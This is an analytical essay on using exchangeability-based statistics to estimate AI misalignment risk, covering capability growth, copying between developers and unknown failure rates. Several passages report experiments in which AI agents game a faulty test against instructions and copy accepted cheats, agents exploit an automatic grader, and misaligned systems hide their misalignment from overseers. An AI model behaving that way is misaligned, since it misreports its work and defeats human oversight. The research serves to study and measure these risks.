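People who have no data sometimes divide their credence equally among the possibilities, but the result depends on how they describe those possibilities. If we give Anthropic's three scenarios equal credence, the pessimistic one gets 33%. If we give the steps of the ten-level scale equal credence, "impossible" gets only 10%. Since every developer fails if alignment is impossible, switching from the scale to the scenarios raises the minimum risk from 10% to 33% without any new evidence.

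Grossi finds the same problem in a published model of AI catastrophe with four layers of protection. Catastrophe is avoided if scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, humanity bans the research, powerful systems have safe goals, or people can detect and disable the dangerous ones. If each layer has a 50% probability of failing once the previous ones have failed, the risk of catastrophe is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. But some ways of detecting dangerous systems rely on other, aligned AI systems, and these methods are useless once alignment has failed. If we divide the last layer into methods that need aligned AI and methods that don't, and treat the two as equally likely, the last layer's probability of failing rises to 75% and the risk of catastrophe to 9.4%.

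There may also be protections that nobody has thought of. Adding one unknown layer with a 50% chance of failure halves the original 6.25%, and adding four such layers reduces it to 0.39%. Grossi concludes that we can probably give only a probability that depends on what we assume about the unknown layers, not a single number or even a range. This is a strong objection to splitting credence equally when we know nothing, but a weaker one against someone who can explain why they think the unknown layers would help a little or a lot. Two people with such reasons can still disagree, and then we need evidence that bears on the disagreement.

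An online essay about unprecedented catastrophes argues that such evidence is often missing. Two people may have different frameworks, the essay's term for ideas about what causes what. If both frameworks predict everything that has happened so far equally well, another uneventful year leaves their disagreement unchanged. The same event can even increase their disagreement. For example, a new model that finds many security flaws might look like a step towards disaster to one person and a step towards safer software to the other.

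A reader objected that aliens who had never seen a meteor strike could still work out from physics what a very large one would do, and that we can similarly learn about AI from what we know of algorithms, economics and politics. The essayist agreed about the aliens, because they would all accept the same physics, but replied that people who disagree about AI disagree about the mechanisms themselves. That seems right about many of the long-standing arguments, but not about all the evidence. The optimistic scenario of 2023 implied that existing techniques would largely be enough, so reports of models that nobody can control count against that scenario in any framework that makes the same prediction.

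### Decisions with unreliable credences

The main reply to these doubts is that people have to act anyway. Suppose delaying a system's release would cost a developer $1 billion and prevent a failure costing $20 billion. The delay is worth paying for if the probability of failure is above 5%. A developer who releases the system without estimating the risk acts as if the probability were below 5%.

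Often we don't need an exact figure. Ann's estimate of 10% and Ben's of 35% are both above 5%, so they can agree on the delay without settling their argument. If the delay cost $4 billion, it would be worthwhile only for a risk above 20%, and they would disagree. An unreliable credence does most harm in decisions like this, where the answer changes within the range of reasonable views.

Anthropic responded to its own uncertainty by building a portfolio of research meant to be useful in several scenarios, and by adopting the rule that people should act as if the world might be pessimistic until there is enough evidence that it isn't. This reduces the need for exact credences but doesn't remove it. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* points out that some strategies help in easy worlds and do harm in hard ones. A technique that makes models behave well on the surface could be enough if alignment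 is easy, but if alignment is hard, the same technique could hide the problem while making the models more useful and more widespread.

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* raises an objection about public policy that the need to act doesn't answer. It accepts that companies and other private decision-makers may find such forecasts helpful, but argues that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they can reasonably accept, and that a guess doesn't provide one. But a government that permits a dangerous project also exposes people to a risk they may not accept, and it can't justify this with an optimistic guess either.

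The essay on unprecedented catastrophes proposes that people with different frameworks can make progress by agreeing, before a test or an expected event, on what each possible result would mean. Suppose Ann and Ben agree in advance that a certain result is ten times as probable if alignment is unsolvable as it is otherwise. If it occurs, Ann's credence that alignment is unsolvable rises from 5% to 34%, and Ben's rises from 30% to 81%. After a second, independent result of the same strength, they are at 84% and 98%. Their credences initially differed by a factor of six, but they would now make the same choice in most decisions, even though nobody showed whose starting credence was better.

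## Where AI development breaks the symmetry

Ann and Ben disagree about the failure rate, but both use a model in which every trial counts the same. AI development departs from that model in several ways, some of which make the estimated risk too low and others too high.

### Capability grows with each generation

Reordering ten generations of AI systems could put the most powerful one first, whereas reordering ten coin tosses changes nothing important. One measure of how systems differ is their time horizon, the length of software task a system completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. At that rate they grow tenfold in a year, so two attempts a year apart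 involve very different systems.

If danger grows with capability, an exchangeable model underestimates the risk. Suppose, for illustration, that alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard. The first generation of systems fails with probability 0.1% if alignment is easy and 2% if it is hard, and the first five generations have all been safe. The table shows the risk for the sixth under three assumptions about the odds of failure, θ/(1 − θ).

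| Change in the odds of failure per generation | Probability of five safe generations | Risk for the sixth generation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 95% | 1.0% |
| Doubling | 77% | 16% |
| Fourfold growth | 39% | 53% |

Five safe generations favour constant odds over fourfold growth by only 2.4 to 1, yet the two predictions differ by a factor of more than 50. An exchangeable model can also overestimate the risk if safety methods improve faster than systems become dangerous, because the odds then shrink with each generation.

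The simplest repair is to condition on capability and judge trials exchangeable only if the systems are about equally capable. Five developers whose systems have similar time horizons could still form an exchangeable group. A regression can then link the groups, so that results at one capability level inform the estimate for the next. But nobody has run a trial at the highest level yet, so the estimate for that level depends heavily on the form of the regression.

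The time horizon is also an imperfect scale for this. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The horizons were less certain, since a systematic error in the human completion times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The risk of misalignment may also depend less on skill at software tasks than on other abilities, such as deceiving the people in charge.

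### Weighted exchangeability

If we know how the odds change between trials, we don't need to sort the trials into groups. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2024), in *De Finetti's theorem and related results for infinite weighted exchangeable sequences*, study sequences that would be exchangeable if it weren't for known differences of this kind. For yes-or-no trials, we can give trial i a weight wᵢ that multiplies its odds of failure. The sequence is weighted exchangeable if

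P(x₁, …, xₙ) = w₁^(x₁) × … × wₙ^(xₙ) × g(x₁, …, xₙ),

where xᵢ is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, and g doesn't depend on the order of the outcomes. With two generations and weights of 1 and 2, this means that if exactly one of them fails, it is twice as likely to be the later one. People can make that judgement without any opinion about how likely failure is.

The natural counterpart of de Finetti's mixture has a baseline failure rate θ, drawn from a mixing distribution, and trial i has odds of failure wᵢθ/(1 − θ). The "doubling" row of the table is a mixture of this kind, with weights 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. Barber and colleagues give a new proof of a result that Steffen Lauritzen published in 1988. Every endless weighted exchangeable sequence with a given set of weights is such a mixture if and only if

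min(w₁, 1/w₁) + min(w₂, 1/w₂) + min(w₃, 1/w₃) + … = ∞.

Weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on satisfy this condition, because 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … grows without limit. Weights that keep doubling do not, because 1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … adds up to only 2, so even an endless record would not reveal the baseline rate. Once the odds are enormous, a trial will almost certainly fail whether θ is 1% or 10%, and we learn hardly anything about θ from its outcome.

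Nobody will build endless generations of AI, and the condition holds again if the odds stop growing at any level. The larger difficulty is that the theorem takes the weights as given. For AI, the weights are among the things we know least about, and we learn little about them from a safe record.

### When the last outcome matters

A trial may also depend on the one just before it. For example, developers might be careful after a failure and careless after a success. Schwarz mentions a weaker symmetry for such cases, called Markov exchangeability. It requires two series to have the same probability if they start with the same outcome and contain the same number of each kind of step. HHTH and HTHH must have the same probability because both start with heads and have one step from heads to heads, one from heads to tails and one from tails to heads.

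The sticky coin, whose tosses tend to repeat the previous one, is Markov exchangeable but not exchangeable. In 1980 Diaconis and Freedman proved a version of de Finetti's theorem for this case. If an endless Markov exchangeable sequence keeps returning to its first outcome, it is a mixture of Markov chains, in which each outcome's probability depends only on the outcome before. There are then two unknown failure rates instead of one, the rate after a success and the rate after a failure.

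Suppose eight projects in a row go success, failure, success, success, success, failure, success, success. Laplace's rule for exchangeable trials gives the ninth project a 30% risk of failure. But both failures came directly after a success, and each was followed by a success. If we apply Laplace's rule separately to projects that follow a success and projects that follow a failure, the risks are 43% and 25%. The eighth project succeeded, so the estimate for the ninth is 43%. This method doesn't account for growing capability, because it still assumes that both rates are constant over time.

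### Pólya's urn

Developers also influence one another by copying methods, and this influence can be undetectable from the outcomes. Suppose there are ten old AI projects, one of which has a fatal flaw. Each new developer copies a project chosen at random from the original ten and those of earlier new developers, and inherits the flaw if that project has it. This is again George Pólya's urn, which gains a ball of the drawn colour at every draw, but now it starts with one red ball (failure) and nine black ones.

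The first developer has a 1/10 risk. If the first fails, two of the 11 balls are red, so the second has a risk of 2/11, or 18%. If the first succeeds, the second has a risk of 1/11, or 9.1%. Each draw therefore changes the next, but the order of the results doesn't affect their probability. One failure among three developers has the same probability wherever it comes:

- failure first: 1/10 × 9/11 × 10/12 = 3/44
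- failure second: 9/10 × 1/11 × 10/12 = 3/44
- failure third: 9/10 × 10/11 × 1/12 = 3/44

For any number of developers, the red draws contribute the factors 1, 2, 3 and so on to the numerator, and the black draws contribute 9, 10, 11 and so on, whatever order they come in, so every series has exactly the same probability as under Beta(1, 9). The chance of at least one failure among five developers is therefore 35.7% whether they work in isolation and share a failure rate drawn from Beta(1, 9) or copy one another as in the urn. The long-run proportion of failures in the urn also follows Beta(1, 9), but it depends on how the early draws fall rather than on a fact fixed in advance.

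So we can't tell from the outcomes alone, however many there are, whether one trial influences another or both depend on a shared unknown. We can find out by intervening. The table compares the two explanations. Both predict an 18% risk for the second developer after the first one fails by itself.

| Intervention | Result with a shared unknown | Result with copying |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Add a deliberately flawed project that the next developer might copy | The next developer's risk stays at 10% | It rises to 18% |
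| Stop the five developers from seeing one another's work | The chance of at least one failure stays at 35.7% | It rises to 41.0% |
| The same isolation | The chance that all five fail stays at 0.05% | It falls to 0.001% |

Another test is to change the suspected common cause. If half the developers switch to an unrelated technique and their failures stop coinciding with the others', the old technique was probably responsible. Policymakers need to know whether failures coincide because of a shared unknown or because of copying. Isolating developers does nothing about a shared unknown, which has to be researched, and that research does little to prevent copying.

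### AI agents that copy cheats

Researchers can plant flawed projects among AI agents to see which agents copy them, but nobody can do this at AI companies. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test, and agents could report the faulty test instead. Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams whose members could see a record of earlier submissions, 94% of those who saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

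That comparison does not prove influence, because what an agent saw in these teams depended on what its teammates had done, and teammates had a common reason to cheat. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of team members cheated. Vaid traced this to a single sentence that told the teams their code would be accepted if it passed the tests they could see. Of 68 agents working alone with this sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and no such sentence.

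The stronger evidence comes from experiments in which Vaid set the number of accepted cheats shown in the record. A single accepted cheat raised the rate of cheating from 44% to 96% for gpt-5.6-luna, the OpenAI model used in most of the experiments, and from 9% to 86% for the older gpt-4.1. The sentence about acceptance was therefore a common cause, and the agents also influenced one another.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in every network. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But only the first cheater was planted, so later exposure wasn't random, and some agents cheated before any of their neighbours had. One possible common cause is frustration with an impossible test. In a separate experiment, agents who saw six honest teammates fail the test cheated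 14% of the time, compared with 0% for those with an empty record. Cheating also depended heavily on the task, as none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated on a second problem.

If we treat copied failures as separate trials, we overestimate how much evidence we have. For example, if sixteen agents cheat after seeing the same act of cheating, we would wrongly count sixteen independent signs that the model is dishonest. We can correct for this by estimating the rate of spontaneous cheating from agents who have seen nobody cheat, and modeling the effect of exposure separately.

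Good behaviour can also spread. When honest agents in the networks posted warnings, cheating reached 12% after three rounds, versus 30% when they stayed silent. In a Google DeepMind experiment with 100 agents working on mathematical conjectures, one agent found a way to exploit the automatic grader. The exploit spread in 27 minutes, but a quarter of the agents reported it, according to *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026).

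Companies learn from each other's failures more slowly, but the effect could be large enough to hide a shared unknown. Suppose two developers have a common failure rate drawn from Beta(1, 9). A failure by the first raises the second's risk to 2/11. If the second learns from that failure and halves its risk, the risk falls to 1/11, the same as if the first had succeeded. The two outcomes would then be independent, even though the developers share an unknown and one influences the other. After a failure by the first, an analyst who ignored this learning would overestimate the second's risk by a factor of two.

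### An unknown that changes

How hard it is to align an AI system may depend on what researchers have discovered and on the kind of system they are building. As both change, old results become less relevant. Suppose that before each trial there is a 10% chance that the failure rate switches to a new value drawn from Beta(1, 9). The estimated risk starts at 10% and falls with each safe trial, but levels off at about 6%. If the failure rate were fixed, the estimate would fall to 3.3% after 20 safe trials and 0.9% after 100. Assuming a fixed rate when it can switch like this therefore leads us to trust old successes too much. We would overestimate the risk under the same assumption if research were steadily lowering the rate.

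A richer model can allow for change by giving recent trials more weight, but we then have to estimate how fast the unknown is changing, and that rate may be increasing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI speeds up research at the company. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own research was probably responsible for most of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check these conclusions.

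Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a loop in which more capable AI does more research, which produces still more capable AI. Davidson thinks a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow this loop. If it doesn't, a safe year will become outdated as evidence about later years sooner than it used to. Safety research may also speed up, so it isn't clear in advance whether the failure rate would rise or fall.

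The situation is worse if a failed system helps build the next one. Suppose a generation of AI has a 5% risk of being misaligned if its predecessor was aligned and a 90% risk if its predecessor was misaligned. If the first generation has a 10% risk, the second has a risk of 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 90%, or 13.5%. The risk reaches 21% by the fifth generation and approaches one third after that.

If people could see which generations were misaligned, they could use a mixture of Markov chains to estimate the two rates from the record. But if misaligned systems hide their misalignment perfectly, the first five generations all look like successes whatever happened. The sixth then has a 23% risk, while someone who used Beta(1, 9) and counted five successes would put it at 6.7%. Changing the statistical model can't recover the missing information, which would have to come from a method that detects hidden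 misalignment, such as inspecting the systems' internal workings.

### A failure that ends the sequence

If a failure is a catastrophe after which nobody can try again, a success can come before a failure but not after one, so the trials that actually take place are not exchangeable. To restore exchangeability, we can model all the trials that would have taken place if nothing had stopped them, and treat those after the catastrophe as missing. The probability of getting through n trials safely is still the average of (1 − θ)ⁿ, so the 35.7% risk for five developers under Beta(1, 9) is unchanged.

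However, the developers no longer have equal chances of being the one that fails. If they try one after another, the first has a 10% chance of causing the catastrophe and the fifth has a 4.9% chance. The fifth developer's chance is lower partly because it may never get to try, and partly because four successes make a low failure rate more likely.

Treating the missing trials as successes would be a mistake, as an example from Barber and colleagues shows, although they don't discuss catastrophes. In their example, an endless sequence has exactly one failure, which comes at the first trial with probability ½, at the second with probability ¼, at the third with probability ⅛, and so on. We would get this sequence if every trial had a 50% chance of ending the world and we recorded a success for every trial that never took place. The sequence is weighted exchangeable with weights ½, ¼, ⅛ and so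 on, as if the danger halved at each trial, but the danger stays at 50% for as long as anyone survives. The sequence is also not a mixture of independent trials with those weights, because such trials can't guarantee exactly one failure.

If the missing trials are handled correctly, the model gives the right probabilities for any given mixing distribution μ. But even apart from survivor selection, people who are still making attempts have seen only successes. If their μ is too optimistic, they won't learn this from a catastrophe in time to use the information. They need evidence from smaller failures, and they must judge how closely those failures resemble the catastrophe they fear.

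### Unknowns that only some developers share

A single shared unknown makes every pair of developers' failures equally correlated. But two companies might use the same safety technique while a third uses another, and all three might face the same basic difficulty. Suppose there is a 4% chance that alignment is unsolvable, in which case everyone fails. If it is solvable, each safety technique independently has a 6.25% chance of not working, and a developer fails only if its technique doesn't work. Each developer's risk of failure is then 1 − 0.96 × 0.9375, or 10%.

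| Techniques among five developers | At least one failure | Five failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One technique for all five | 10% | 10% |
| One technique for three developers, another for two | 15.6% | 4.4% |
| Five different techniques | 30.5% | 4.0% |

Using more techniques makes it more likely that somebody fails and less likely that everybody does, but it can't bring the chance that everybody fails below 4%.

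In the middle row, if one of the three developers that share a technique fails, the other two are certain to fail, while the two using the other technique each have a 44% risk. An exchangeable model would give all four the average risk of 72%, which is too low for the first pair and too high for the second. A hierarchical model that groups developers by technique avoids this error if we know which technique each developer uses.

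Grouping developers gets harder if they also share training data, evaluation methods or suppliers in different combinations. For each of these factors, there are 52 ways to divide five developers into groups, and five outcomes aren't enough to determine which division is right. The grouping has to be based on information about the companies, and they keep some of that information secret.

It isn't always obvious which factors matter, either. A model's tendency to copy cheats may depend on the particular model and task as much as on the company that developed it. In Vaid's experiments, all the OpenAI models copied accepted cheats, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never did, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. That difference could reflect a tendency shared by one company's models, but two smaller open models from other developers also copied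 cheats, and Vaid cites another experiment in which an earlier Claude model copied far more often than one of OpenAI's.

### When more detail stops helping

All these repairs describe the trials in more detail, by adding facts such as how capable the system was, what happened just before, whose work the developer copied and which technique the developer used. With enough detail, every trial differs from the others and forms its own group. Its outcome is then evidence about the others only through whatever we assume connects the groups. To build a useful model, we have to stop adding detail while several trials still count as alike, or else have good support for the connection we assume between groups.

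We can often do this for techniques that known groups of developers share, for copying that we can trace, and for moderate differences in capability. We can't do it for the first system far more capable than any before it, or for misalignment that passes undetected from one generation to the next. A richer model can include both possibilities, but their probabilities will stay at the values we chose, because the record of past trials contains no evidence that would change them.
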